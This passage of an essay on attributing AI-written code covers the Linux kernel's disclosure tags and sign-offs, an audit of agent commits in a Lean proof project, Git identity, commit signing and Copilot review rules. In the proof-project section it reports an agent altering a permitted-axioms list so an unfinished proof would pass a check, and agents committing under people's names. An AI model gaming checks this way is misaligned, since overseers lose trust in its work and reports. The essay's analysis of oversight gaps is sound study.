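But Babka's argument applies to cover letters too, since a contributor who leaves out a tag to avoid extra scrutiny has the same reason to leave out a paragraph. Moving the disclosure to the cover letter may produce better disclosures from willing contributors, but it gives others no new reason to disclose.

### From Git history to the cover letter

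A cover letter reaches the reviewers, who have the most immediate use for it. Ruiz could write in hers that Claude found the fault in the fan driver and drafted the fix, and that she rewrote the error handling and tested it on two laptops. These details would help Holm far more than the tag "Assisted-by: LLM".

The letter doesn't become part of the commit, however. Git discards it, along with any comments below the dividing line in a single patch, when a maintainer applies the change. While the tag existed, this command listed every commit that had one between two versions of Linux:

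```
git log --no-merges --grep="^Assisted-by:" v7.2..v7.3-rc7
```

Anyone who wants the same list for later versions will have to find and read each commit's original email in the mailing list archive. The archive is public, and many commits link to the email. But checking 18,533 commits this way would be a research project, and the wording will vary between emails. Software could do some of the checking, but it might miss vague descriptions.

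This matters most for the uses that Cook, Rostedt and Corbet had in mind. Suppose researchers discover in 2028 that coding agents often fail to release a certain kind of lock. With tags, kernel developers could have started with the commits that mentioned AI. Now they would have to search all the code. They ought to do that anyway, since so many commits lacked the tag. The August change had already made it impossible to pick out one model's work.

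Hardly anyone seems to have used the tag for this purpose while it existed. When the second release candidate of Linux 7.3 was unusually large in September, Torvalds joked that AI was easy to blame. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, noted that the kernel had a tag that could help settle whether AI was responsible, and that nobody had checked. This supports Layton's complaint that developers were collecting data without a purpose. But the tag was only a few months old, and the rulings or security problems that would have made it valuable may take years to appear.

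The maintainers who stripped tags came close to prohibiting disclosure in the commit. The unofficial Apache draft described earlier does the opposite, having contributors explain in the commit message which parts the AI drafted. Anyone who gets an Apache project's code would also get that explanation, including a company that never reads the project's mailing list. Stripping the tags gives kernel maintainers a shorter history with less advertising. The choice affects accountability less than it seems, because both projects still have a named contributor, but it does affect how much a later reader knows about what to ask.

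### Can a person certify a model's code?

The ban on agents' signatures only helps if the person who signs instead can truthfully make the sign-off statement. With code from a model, they may not be able to, because the code might belong to someone else or to no one.

A model can reproduce code from its training data. If Claude Code copied forty lines into Ruiz's fan driver from a company's proprietary driver, her statement under clause (a) would be false, and she would have no practical way to know. Clause (b) is less strict, since it covers only what she knows, but it assumes that she can identify the earlier work and its licence. Clause (c) does not apply, because it requires another person who has certified the code, and Claude Code is not a person. Corbet wrote in 2025 that submitters are unlikely to be in a better position than maintainers to judge the copyright status of a model's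 output. The Linux Foundation tells developers to make sure that the output contains no existing copyrighted material, guidance that Hocko called "quite vague".

Other projects concluded that nobody could sign for AI-generated code. QEMU, which makes software for running virtual machines, began declining AI-generated contributions in 2025, saying that contributors could not satisfy the DCO while the legal status of a model's output was unsettled. Gentoo, a version of Linux, had banned AI-assisted contributions in 2024. The operating system NetBSD began presuming that year that AI-generated code was tainted unless its core team approved it in writing. Fedora, another version of Linux, however, began accepting AI-assisted contributions in October 2025, as long as the contributor took responsibility and disclosed significant use.

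The kernel's approach is closest to Fedora's. It rests on the fact that a sign-off never guaranteed where code came from. A programmer could always sign off on code copied from a former employer, and Holm could not have detected it, but that programmer would usually have known and so would have been lying. Ruiz, who used an AI tool, could sign in good faith and still be wrong. A court or a copyright owner can see from her signature whom to ask, and she can say which tool she used and when. But her signature is much weaker evidence of the code's origin than it would be if she had written the code herself.

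The possibility that nobody owns the code is easier to reconcile with the DCO. The US Copyright Office's registration guidance, which LPAR quotes, allows people who use AI to "claim copyright protection for their own contributions" to a work, but they must say which parts the AI generated. The Office added in a January 2025 report that prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be the author of the output. Ruiz might therefore own no copyright in a fix that she only requested. Under clause (a), however, she certifies that she has the right to submit the code, and anyone may submit code that nobody owns. She also certifies that she created it at least in part. That claim is doubtful if she typed one sentence and changed nothing, but much easier to defend if she rewrote some of the code, as Carvalho Chehab's rule would have required for anything the AI wrote.

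The licence is a bigger problem. Linux uses the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a modified kernel to share its source code. The GPL relies on copyright, so it cannot protect code that has none. LPAR argues that the kernel project has made this worse because, with the tags gone, nobody can tell which parts AI generated. It concludes that nobody can claim copyright in the kernel in the United States, and that companies will be able to distribute modified versions without sharing the source code.

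That goes much too far. The kernel has more than 41 million lines, most of them older than coding agents, and a developer who sues over a breach of the GPL can rely on code they wrote by hand. The tag would not have satisfied the Copyright Office either, because it never showed which lines came from the AI. LPAR also cites LWN's report, which mentions companies that use LLMs to help maintain private kernels, as a sign that kernel developers understand the danger. But the GPL has always let a company change Linux privately, as long as it doesn't distribute the result.

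LPAR has a better case about new code. Suppose a developer wrote a driver in 2026 with a lot of AI help and wants to enforce the GPL against a company that copied only that driver. The developer would have to show which parts were human work. A careful cover letter would be better evidence of this than the old tag, but having no cover letter would be worse than having the tag.

### A signature when review can't keep up

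*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people formally in charge of automated systems can absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them without warning in the middle of an emergency.

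Ruiz is in a better position than those pilots. She can spend a week reading the fix to her fan driver, and if she still doesn't understand it, she can delete it. The kernel's instructions for fixing bugs help preserve this choice by stating that an assistant "must never send anything itself". They also require it to report what it could not build or test. It is fair to blame Ruiz if she signs without reading the fix.

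It would be less fair if her employer expected ten patches a day. Corbet wrote in 2025 that companies were pushing their developers to use AI tools, and a sign-off names the developer, not the manager who set the target. Such a developer still chooses to sign, but could lose their job for refusing. Elish's concept fits best in this situation, which neither the DCO nor the kernel's AI rules address.

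Maintainers have a different problem, because they do not choose how many patches arrive. Linux 7.4 took in 19,671 commits during its merge window, the roughly two weeks when Torvalds accepts new work. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) quotes the news site Phoronix, which called it the busiest on record. On November 8, Torvalds (2026) wrote in *Linux 7.4-rc2* that AI had also driven many of the fixes in the next test version, and that he would stop repeating this because people could take it for granted. He did report one hopeful sign from the maintainer of bpf, a part of the kernel that runs small programs safely, who said that fixes were now arriving faster than new bug reports.

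If Holm receives more patches than she can read closely, her sign-off under clause (c) can still be true, because she certifies that Ruiz gave her the patch and had certified it, and that she has not changed it. Someone who finds a fault also still has two people to contact. But Holm would then be a guarantor only in Smith's sense. Readers tend to assume that a maintainer's name means the maintainer checked the code, and that assumption becomes less reliable as the number of patches grows.

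The maintainers have responded by making it easier to refuse patches. Babka wanted to let them use their judgment and give low priority to what they considered AI "slop", without worrying that others would call them irresponsible. The board's guidelines already allow a maintainer to ask for more testing, demand an explanation or reject a patch outright. Stoakes expected that newcomers would eventually start with no trust and have to build it up, which he disliked but thought unavoidable.

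Letting maintainers refuse patches protects the value of a signature better than a tag could, because they aren't forced to sign for code that nobody has understood. But it puts newcomers at a disadvantage. One developer in the discussion noted that small clean-up patches were never very useful in themselves, and that their purpose was to get people excited enough to stay. An AI can now produce such patches in any quantity, so a beginner who sends one may struggle to show that a person worth teaching is behind it.

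Experienced developers need reviewers too. In October, Torvalds posted ten patches to make reading faster when many processors read the same file. He said that Claude Code had written the implementation, tests and first documentation, and had reviewed the code under his direction, while he ran the benchmarks himself. Other developers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the exact timing of events. Torvalds passed further work on the patches to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same bottleneck before.

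## Agents committing under human accounts in a proof-formalisation project

The kernel's rules depend on a person deciding to put a name on a patch. In one mathematics project, agents put people's names on most of their commits without anyone having decided that they should. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe using agents to write a Lean proof of a theorem behind MIP\* = RE. MIP\* = RE is a result in quantum complexity theory about what someone can verify by questioning two powerful but untrusted computers that share entangled particles.

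The Lean proof took 63 days. People set the goals, planned the proof with the agents and decided what to do about gaps in the published argument. One of the mathematicians who proved the original theorem helped check that the final statement and its definitions mean what they should. But agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean and, according to Lu and colleagues, made every commit in the repository.

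### The audit of 2,778 commits

The team audited the project's history up to June 24, 2026. They grouped each author's names and addresses, then searched the author fields and Co-Authored-By trailers for agents.

| Name in the author field | Trailer naming an agent | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent | Not needed | 464 | 16.7% |
| A person | Yes | 324 | 11.7% |
| A person | No | 1,990 | 71.6% |
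| All commits | | 2,778 | 100% |

Git's ordinary history listing lists people as authors on 2,314 commits (324 + 1,990), or 83.3% of the total. The trailers and author names together show agents in 788 commits (464 + 324), or 28.4%. A reader who checked both would still wrongly conclude that people had written 1,990 commits alone and another 324 together with an agent. A researcher who used the author names to compare the mistakes of people and agents would be comparing two sets of commits written by agents.

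The project averaged 33 commits per active day, which might lead a reader to suspect that agents were making them. But the only direct evidence that agents made all of them is the team's own statement. The team knows how it worked, but it also had an interest in attributing a high share of commits to agents, because the paper presents their work as its main achievement. If people made a few of the commits, no one could tell which ones from the log.

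### How Git picks a name

Lu and colleagues explain that in the early phase, agents running in developers' terminals inherited the Git credentials of the machine and committed without trailers. Git's manual page *git-commit(1)* lists the places where Git looks for a name and address, and Git's setup guide explains which settings file overrides which. Together they give this order:

| Order | Where Git looks | What it applies to |
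|---|---|---|
| 1 | Environment variables such as `GIT_AUTHOR_NAME` | Programs that start with those variables set |
| 2 | The repository's settings | One copy of one repository |
| 3 | The user's settings | Everything that user does on the machine |
| 4 | The machine's settings | Every user of the machine |
| 5 | The environment variable `EMAIL` (address only) | Programs that start with it set |
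| 6 | The user's login name and the machine's network name | Whatever is still missing |

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives from whatever started it. Git looks up the name and the email address separately and uses the first value it finds for each.

Ana Ruiz, the invented programmer from earlier sections, could end up with her name on an agent's commit as follows:

1. Two years ago, Ruiz set up her laptop and typed her name and address into her user settings, as Git's guide recommends.
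2. Today she opens a terminal and starts Claude Code. The operating system runs it under her user account, with her settings and environment variables.
3. Claude Code fixes a fault and runs `git commit`. No environment variable contains a name and the repository has no settings of its own, so Git takes "Ana Ruiz" from her user settings.
4. Claude Code uploads the commit with the login saved on the laptop.
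5. GitHub finds that the address in the commit belongs to Ruiz's account and links the commit to her profile.

Nothing has malfunctioned. The last time Ruiz made a decision about her name was in step 1, long before the code existed.

To keep an agent's commits from being recorded under a human's name, someone has to give the agent a name that takes precedence when Git looks up the author. Tietze's recommended settings do this through environment variables. Later in the MIP\* = RE project, the team gave its agents dedicated bot identities and set up co-author trailers. GitHub's Copilot agent has a separate account from the start.

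An agent may not use the email address set in Git, even when that address is correct. Aident AI's *Claude Code Using Your Personal Email* relays a bug report from July 2026. The user had set a no-reply address, but Claude Code overrode it for ten commits by passing Git the address of the user's Anthropic account on the command line. The report comes from one user, Aident AI sells a related product, and Anthropic had not confirmed whether the behaviour was intended. Hexcles, in *Cloud Agent injects the wrong email in the Co-authored-by git hook*, complains that Cursor's agent used a personal address for company work. In both cases, the address belonged to the right person.

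### Addresses that lead to the wrong person or to nobody

According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits*, GitHub shows an "unrecognized author" when the email address in a commit matches no account. If the address belongs to somebody else's account, GitHub links the commit to that person. In the GitHub forum thread *UNKNOWN USER committed to my project*, a user was alarmed to find two commits attributed to a stranger called "ich123". The user had made both commits with an address already connected to the stranger's account.

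If Ruiz runs an agent on a rented server where nobody has configured Git, Git may reach the last row of the table and build an address such as `root@build7.example.com`. It may instead refuse to commit and print "Please tell me who you are", as Copes describes for a fresh installation in *Git fundamentals*. An agent that gets this message can make up a name and carry on. Git's `user.useConfigOnly` setting stops Git from guessing names and addresses, but it is off by default and does not stop an agent from supplying its own.

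Some services supply a default email address when one is missing. Blocks' *Git configuration* explains that the service uses the user's address if it has one, then the address of the user's workspace, and otherwise `task@blocks.team`. Commits from unrelated customers could therefore have the same address. A code-hosting service from Huawei Cloud defaults to `user_iid@example.com`, which the company advises users to change as soon as possible. Nobody can receive mail there, because example.com is reserved for examples. These defaults are arguably worse than an error message, since the commit looks complete and nobody has a reason to correct it.

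A reader can trace some no-reply addresses to a person. UCSB Library's *Setting Up Git* (2025) shows the form that GitHub gives to people who want to keep their email private: `ID+username@users.noreply.github.com`. Mail to this address goes unanswered, but the address identifies one account, and a reader can contact its owner through GitHub. Wessman's *README* recommends an address of the same form for automated workflows, with the username `github-actions[bot]`. That address identifies GitHub's bot but doesn't show whose workflow made the commit. Without the number at the front, the same bot shows up as two different users.

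### What the unmarked commits leave open

Suppose a mathematician finds a badly chosen definition in the MIP\* = RE library and wants to know how it got there. If the definition came from one of the 1,990 unmarked commits, the commit records a person's name, a time and a description of the change, but does not identify the agent. The team ran four agent programs with more than a dozen models, so the mathematician could not easily check whether the same model had made the same mistake elsewhere.

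Finding the session would be just as hard. Lu and colleagues recovered 56,089 records of model use, but the dated ones run only from April 1 to May 22. The project began on March 7, so there are no dated records to compare with commits from its first 25 days, when agents were committing under inherited names.

The person named in a commit had not necessarily asked for the change. One saved prompt contained instructions for an agent to "Continue to address the opened issues", run several subagents in parallel and merge pull requests once the reviews agreed. A person who entered it in the evening could find dozens of commits under their name in the morning, none of which they had specifically requested. GitHub also started repair agents when a check failed, without a new instruction from anyone. After five repairs in a row, the process stopped and left the problem to the maintainers.

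The record also doesn't show whether a person looked at the change. Agents reviewed and merged pull requests, so a merge is not evidence that a person had read the code. On GitHub, bot accounts opened all 6,426 discussions about particular lines, and developers' accounts posted 782 of the 790 replies. Agents wrote those 782 replies, so the discussions can look as if people dealt with problems that bots had raised.

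GitHub's pages still contain some information that the commits lack. On May 20, an agent altered a list of permitted axioms so that an unfinished proof would pass a check. An audit detected this 14 minutes later, and the altered list never reached the main version of the library. Lu and colleagues traced the change to an automated repair session on a particular pull request. They could then explain what had gone wrong, which they could not have learned from a name in the author field.

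### Why the early history stayed as it was

The new bot identities applied only to later commits. GitHub's *Setting your username in Git* states that changing the name does not affect past commits, and *Email addresses* adds that old commits remain associated with the old address.

To mark the 1,990 commits, the team would have had to rewrite almost the whole history, giving each rewritten commit a new ID. The paper cites more than two dozen commits by ID, including the snapshot behind its figures, and those references would no longer have matched the repository's history. GitHub advises against uploading a rewritten history to a shared repository because it can disrupt collaborators and corrupt pull requests, and this repository had 1,790 merged pull requests.

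Git can attach notes to old commits without changing their IDs, though downloading a repository does not fetch the notes by default. The bigger obstacle is that the team lacked complete session records. It could truthfully have added "written by an agent" to every commit, but it could not have added which agent, on whose instructions, or whether a person had checked the result. Lu and colleagues corrected the general impression in their paper and left the commits unchanged.

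### When a human name is enough

Some programmers would say that the 1,990 unmarked commits never needed correcting, because the human name on each one identifies the person accountable for it. Lamb, who uses coding agents and wants to keep track of what they write, argues that a developer who lets an agent "go wild and commit without review" is still accountable for the result. On this view, the 464 commits under agents' names are the problem, because no person appears as their author.

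This view of accountability is reasonable and doesn't require anyone to hide the agent. Lamb starts agents through a small script that adds the tool to the developer's name, so a line of code might be attributed to "Marty Lamb [AI:Codex]". The script keeps the email address from the developer's settings, so GitHub can still link the commit to the developer's account. Lamb admits that the method works only if the agent makes the commit itself, and that if somebody combines several commits into one, either all the lines get the label or none do, whoever wrote them.

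But the argument depends on the name belonging to one person who knows agents are using it. kody-w did not know, and afterwards asked for a log of every copy, upload and pull request an agent makes outside the user's machine. Without such a log, the owner of an account may first learn of a change when someone complains about it.

The assumption also fails if several people share an account. Suppose Ruiz sets up a server for her company's agents and enters her name in the settings. Her colleague Ben Okafor then logs in to the same account and starts three agents, which commit under Ruiz's name. A customer who received a wrong invoice would contact Ruiz, who has never seen the code and cannot tell from the log whether Okafor's agents or her own wrote it. Okafor could explain what he asked for, but he does not appear in the record.

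The company could fix this by running Okafor's sessions under his own name, or at least by recording who started each session so that Ruiz can pass the complaint to him. Alternatively, it could make Ruiz answerable for everything that comes from the server. She would have to agree to this and be able to see what the agents do, stop them and refuse access to colleagues, since she would otherwise be blamed for work she could not control.

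The MIP\* = RE project largely avoided this problem because it was small. The paper has four authors and credits three of them with developing the software and validating the results. The authors state that they checked all of the paper's content and "take responsibility for it". A mathematician with a question about the library can write to them without knowing which of them started a particular agent. In a company with 400 developers and one shared server, there could be nobody who recognises the work from the same kind of log.

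## GitHub's Copilot agent, commit signatures and session logs

The MIP\* = RE team could not reconstruct which agent had made many of its early commits, or at whose request. GitHub records both for its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers instead of a developer's machine. A developer gives it a task, for instance by assigning it an issue (an entry in a project's list of faults and requests), and it writes the code and opens a pull request. The developer has to log in to give it a task, so GitHub can identify the account responsible without relying on a name typed into Git's settings.

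### Author, co-author and log link

Ana Ruiz, the invented programmer with the invoice fault, could assign that fault to Copilot. Copilot would then be the author of the resulting commits and Ruiz the co-author. Since March 2026, as GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* explains, a trailer has also linked each commit to a log of the session that produced it. The message might end like this:

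```
Co-authored-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com>
Agent-Logs-Url: (web address of the session log)
```

Copilot's agent is listed as the commit's author and the person as co-author, the reverse of Claude Code's default. "Requested-by" would be more accurate than "Co-author" for someone who may have typed one sentence, but readers can still see from the line who started the work.

According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, the log contains the agent's written reasoning and the tools it used to understand the repository, make its changes and test them. If a customer complains about the new rounding rule, Okafor, Ruiz's colleague, can look up what she asked for and whether the agent opened the customer's contract. The written reasoning may not match how the model chose the rule, which was Mo's worry about agents' explanations, so the list of files the agent opened and commands it ran is better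 evidence.

Anyone with access to the repository can read a cloud session. Users can archive these sessions but can't delete them, so Ruiz could not remove an embarrassing prompt after the complaint. jorgebalderas (2025), a Microsoft employee, states in the post *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* that GitHub keeps the logs for the life of the account on its business plans. In an August 2026 post, *Two GitHub Copilot Defaults Your Legal Team Hasn't Seen*, the software vendor Hyrax also says the cloud agent's data is kept indefinitely.

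GitHub calls the link permanent, but it is less durable than the commit that contains it. Copies of a repository can outlast the company's GitHub account, and the link in those copies would then presumably stop working. A customer who receives the source code of a private project can't open the session log either. For an audit inside the company, though, the log provides what the MIP\* = RE team lacked.

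### What a signature covers

The author, the co-author and the link in a commit are all text that anyone can type. safnet (2025) demonstrated this by copying the Copilot agent's details into the author field of a handmade commit, which then looked like Copilot's work on GitHub. safnet pointed out that the fake lacked GitHub's green "Verified" badge, but in June 2025 the agent's real commits lacked it too, because the agent could not yet sign them. The agent has signed every commit since April 2026, as GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced.

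Ruiz can sign her own commits to show that whoever made them held her key. The process goes like this:

1. Ruiz creates a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures and stays on her computer. The public key can only check them, and she adds it to her GitHub account.
2. When she commits, Git assembles the commit's contents, from the ID of the project's files to the message with its trailers.
3. A signing program computes a hash of these contents and uses the private key to produce a signature from the hash.
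4. Git puts the signature in the commit's header and computes the commit's own ID from everything, including the signature.
5. When she uploads the commit, GitHub checks the signature against the public keys on her account. If one fits, GitHub shows the label "Verified".

The signature covers the code indirectly, through the ID of the files, so changing one digit in the rounding rule invalidates the signature. Someone without Ruiz's private key can still type her name into the name fields, but can't produce a signature that matches her public key.

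The "Verified" label concerns the committer's key, and the committer need not be the author, so the label means less than many readers probably assume. Okafor could put Ruiz's name in the author field, leave his own as committer and sign with his own key, and by default GitHub would show "Verified". Ruiz can guard against this by turning on an optional setting called vigilant mode. Okafor's commit would then show "Partially verified" because, according to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, the signature "doesn't guarantee the consent of the author". Unsigned commits in her name, which normally have no label, would show "Unverified".

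Copilot's signature doesn't establish Ruiz's consent either, because she didn't make it. The signature protects the line that names her from later changes, but a reader who wants to know whether she gave Copilot the task has to trust GitHub's record of her login.

GitHub also stores the result of its first check, and the label stays even if the owner later revokes the key or leaves the company. That makes sense for legitimate commits, since Ruiz's old signatures are still genuine after she changes jobs. But if a thief used her key for a week before she noticed, the thief's commits would keep their label after she revoked the key.

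Genuine commits can also lose their signatures. GitHub's "Rebase and merge" option for accepting a pull request creates modified copies of the commits, which GitHub can't sign for the original committer. If Okafor merges Copilot's work this way, the copies can keep the text that names Copilot and links to the log, but without the signature that supported it. A missing badge in the project's main history is therefore weak evidence of forgery.

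### Keys that last for years and keys that last for minutes

Ruiz's key is tied to her only because she added it to her account. GitHub recommends GPG or SSH keys for most individuals, while a third type, S/MIME, relies on certificates that an employer issues. SSH keys are the simplest to create, and Ruiz can reuse the one she already logs in with. GPG keys take more work but can carry an expiry date or a notice that the owner has revoked them. With either SSH or GPG, Ruiz has to look after a private key for as long as she uses it, and Red Hat's *Signing git commits* warns that people can lose or share such keys.

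Gitsign, a tool from the open-source project Sigstore, avoids this by using a new key for only a short time. When Ruiz commits, gitsign creates a temporary key pair and her browser opens a login page. After she logs in, Sigstore issues a certificate that links the temporary key to her email address. Gitsign signs the commit and records the signature in Rekor, a public log that nobody can edit without detection. Anyone can later confirm that the certificate was valid when she used it, even after it has expired. In Sigstore's example, the check reports a "Good signature" from a particular email address and a valid entry in the log.

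| | GPG or SSH key | Gitsign |
|---|---|---|
| Life of the private key | Often years | Minutes |
| Link to a person | The person adds the public key to a GitHub account | The person logs in, and a certificate names the account |
| Public record | The commit and GitHub's label | The commit and an entry in Rekor |
| If a thief copies the key | The thief can sign until someone notices | The key is soon useless |
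| Label on GitHub | Verified | Unverified, as of mid-2025 |

Sigstore's *Gitsign FAQ* gives two reasons for the label in the last row. GitHub does not trust Sigstore's certificates, and an ordinary check treats them as invalid once they expire. GitHub would have to consult Rekor to see that they were valid when the commit was signed. A reader who relies on the label would therefore distrust the commit with the better public record of who logged in and when.

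Gitsign can also sign commits made by programs. Chainguard, a software security company, explains that GitHub gives each automated workflow a short-lived token, which gitsign exchanges for a certificate in the workflow's name. The certificate would show whose workflow made a commit, which the `github-actions[bot]` address doesn't. Other proposals cover the additional credentials needed by an agent that works across several services.

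### An agent with its owner's key

Ruiz has configured Git to sign all her commits with her SSH key. In the morning she types the key's passphrase, and her laptop keeps the key unlocked for the day. She starts Copilot CLI, a version of the agent that runs in a terminal. It normally needs approval before changing files or running risky commands, but she gives it full permission so that it can keep working during lunch.

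While Ruiz is still at lunch, the agent changes the rounding rule and runs `git commit`. Git takes her name from her settings and calls the signing program to sign the commit. The key is unlocked, so no prompt appears. The agent uploads the commit, GitHub finds her public key on her account, and the commit appears as Ana Ruiz's work with a green "Verified" label.

The valid signature proves that whoever or whatever made this commit could use Ruiz's key, and that nobody has altered the commit since. It doesn't show whether Ruiz or a program on her laptop made it, and apart from an optional co-author line, the commit would look the same if she had written every character. kody-w's dark mode commit could also have had a "Verified" label if the laptop it was made on had held an unlocked signing key. Signing would have made the 1,990 unmarked commits in the MIP\* = RE project more convincing without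 making the names on them more accurate.

The company may not have a log to consult either. Local Copilot sessions are private by default, and Ruiz can delete them. GitHub notes that the company's audit log leaves out prompts that users send to Copilot locally. Since July 2026, large customers that manage their employees' GitHub accounts have been able to collect prompts, responses and tool calls from local sessions as well (GitHub, *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*, 2026). An administrator has to switch this on, so a company that waits for a complaint before doing so may have no record of the session.

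Gitsign might have alerted Ruiz, since the login page would have opened in her browser. A hardware key that needs a touch for each signature would have made the agent wait until she came back. Either would have given her a chance to look at the change. But a person who approves thirty of these requests a day will soon touch the key without looking, and an agent that controls the browser might complete the login by itself.

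### An agent with its own key

This time Ruiz assigns Copilot cloud agent to fix the fault. The agent works in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers. According to GitHub's *Application card*, it takes instructions only from people with write access to the repository, and it can upload only to a single branch, never directly to the main version. Its commit lists Copilot as author and Ruiz as co-author, links to the session log, and has a "Verified" label for the agent's signature.

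The signature now proves that the commit came from GitHub's agent and that nobody has altered it since, so safnet's trick would no longer produce a convincing fake. Readers depend on GitHub, which runs both the agent and the check, but GitHub has little reason to disown its agent's commits.

The signature still doesn't prove that Ruiz, or anyone else, has read the change. Vazquez-Elsayed makes this point in *Signed Agent Commits Prove Authorship, Not Correctness*, and worries that teams already confuse "signed" with "safe". Copilot's signatures made that mistake more serious. GitHub lets a project refuse unsigned commits, and until April 2026 this rule kept the agent out completely. safnet had to switch the rule off to accept the agent's work. A team that had treated the rule as a rough guarantee of human work lost that guarantee when the agent began signing commits, even though the team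 hadn't changed any settings.

### Who may approve the pull request

Evidence that somebody read the change has to come from the review. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that if a repository requires approvals, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the work does not count. Ruiz can comment on the code and ask for changes, but another reviewer has to approve it. Without this rule, she could give Copilot the task, approve the result and merge it, and the pull request would still show Copilot as the author and Ruiz as the reviewer.

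The rule applies only if the repository requires approvals. Otherwise, Ruiz can merge Copilot's work without anyone else's approval. By default, a person must also click a button before the project's automated workflows run on the agent's changes. GitHub advises people to inspect the changes before clicking, because workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. Clicking the button lets the workflows run but doesn't mean the code is good enough to merge.

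Until September 2026 the separate approver had to be a person, and Copilot's code reviews counted only as comments. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required number of approvals. The feature is off by default, and a repository's administrators can limit it to certain files, such as documentation. Copilot's approval lapses if someone adds new commits, as a human reviewer's does.

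A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's cloud agent. Neither announcement specifies whether Copilot's approval can count when the cloud agent wrote the pull request. If it can, Ruiz could request a change that the cloud agent writes and Copilot's reviewer approves, and it could be merged without a person reading it.

The answer doesn't affect the laptop example, where the pull request is in Ruiz's name and so looks like human work. Copilot's approval can then satisfy the rule wherever an administrator has enabled it. The record would show a named programmer, a verified signature and an independent approval, even though only AI systems had looked at the code.

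GitHub advises using Copilot's reviews "to supplement human reviews, not to replace them", and warns that Copilot can miss problems, especially in large or complex changes. According to GitHub's instructions for code review, Copilot takes a project's review guidelines from the branch under review, not from the main version, so a pull request can change the guidelines Copilot uses to review it. A company that lets Copilot approve anything should at least require human approval for changes to those guideline files and to anything that affects customers' bills.

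### What SLSA adds

Ruiz's customers can't see any of these settings. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a security standard for how organisations produce software, is partly meant to give outsiders that information. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels for the handling of source code, each of which includes the ones below it:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version-control system |
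| 2 | Preserve the history and issue source provenance for each new version |
| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own rules, such as required tests, and record that enforcement |
| 4 | Have two trusted persons agree to every change to protected branches |

Source provenance is a record of when and how a version of the code was created and who contributed to it. The hosting service produces it at the time of the change, in a form that is hard to tamper with. A contributor's own machine can make a commit signature, which covers only what is in the commit, while a provenance record can also include events on the hosting service, such as Okafor's approval. Anyone with access to the code must also be able to see its provenance. The hosting service also issues a shorter summary of the level that each version meets.

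The standard recommends that services attribute actions to identities they have authenticated, which would rule out relying on the free text in Git's author field. This recommendation doesn't help when an agent uses a person's login. In the laptop example, the service authenticated Ruiz's account and would record her as the contributor.

Level 4 is stricter about who counts as a reviewer than GitHub's approval rule. SLSA defines a trusted person as "a human who is authorized" to propose and approve changes, so an approval by Copilot would not count. Each change needs two trusted persons, either one to upload it and another to review it, or two to review it. If Copilot uploads the invoice fix, the rule seems to require two people to review it. Ruiz could be one of them under SLSA, but GitHub wouldn't count her approval, so the company would have to record her review another way or find a second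 colleague to review the fix.

If the agent uploads the same fix from Ruiz's laptop, the service treats it as a trusted person's work and requires only one reviewer. The company would then formally reach Level 4 with half as many reviewers. For the level to mean the same in both cases, an organisation has to give its local agents their own accounts.

SLSA allows exceptions for a "trusted robot", such as a program that moves code between repositories or Dependabot, which updates the outside software a project uses. No single person must be able to change the robot's identity or program. A coding agent could meet that definition and still do whatever one developer prompts it to do, so exempting it would defeat the purpose of requiring two people to agree. The standard permits exemptions only in "explicitly defined contexts", and a company should apply that limit strictly.

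Even at Level 4, the record proves that two people approved a change but not that they understood it. The standard recommends that reviews cover at least the security of the code, but it can't measure how closely anyone looked. Okafor could approve the invoice fix in ten seconds. Unlike in the earlier examples, though, he would have made a decision about this particular change under his own name, and the company could ask him to explain it.

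### Does a bot author hide the people?

If Copilot is listed as the author, someone tracing the overcharge through Git's ordinary history sees only the name of a program. Ruiz's manager could conclude that "Copilot did it" and look no further. Lamb's view is that a developer who lets an agent commit without review is still accountable, which seems to favour leaving the developer's name in the author field.

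GitHub's arrangement answers much of this objection because it names Ruiz in the same commit and requires someone else's approval wherever the project requires approval. GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) describes a related change to the automatic lists of what is new in a release, which used to credit the agent's work to Copilot alone and now name the person who asked for it, "with" Copilot. GitHub presents this as recognition for developers, but it also gives users of the software a person to contact.

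Readers of Copilot's commits therefore get accurate attribution as well as a human name, whereas readers of the laptop commit get only the name.

Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* correctly states that co-authorship makes attribution clear, but this isn't enough to establish accountability. GitHub adds Ruiz's name automatically, so she certifies nothing, unlike a kernel developer who signs off on a patch. Okafor approves the change deliberately, but his approval is stored on GitHub, not in the commit. When the customer complains, Ruiz can say she relied on Okafor's review, and he can say he checked the code against her request, which never mentioned contracts.

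The company can decide in advance that whoever gives Copilot a task answers for the result, and that the approver answers for the quality of the review. Ruiz would then have to deal with the customer, and Okafor would have to explain why he missed the problem. Ruiz should know this before she assigns the task, because GitHub will put her name on the commit whether or not she has agreed to it.

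## Optional co-author lines and the detection of unmarked commits

GitHub runs the servers its cloud agent works on, so it can put the agent's name on every commit the agent makes. An agent on a developer's own machine usually leaves only a line of text in the commit message, which the developer can change or switch off. Developers who never open the settings get the tool maker's default, so a project's commit history partly reflects the choices of a few companies.

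### What each tool adds

| Tool | Default mark on a commit | How the user changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A co-author line naming the Claude model | One setting removes the line, another replaces its text |
| Codex | None, unless the user turns on an experimental feature | `commit_attribution` replaces or removes the line |
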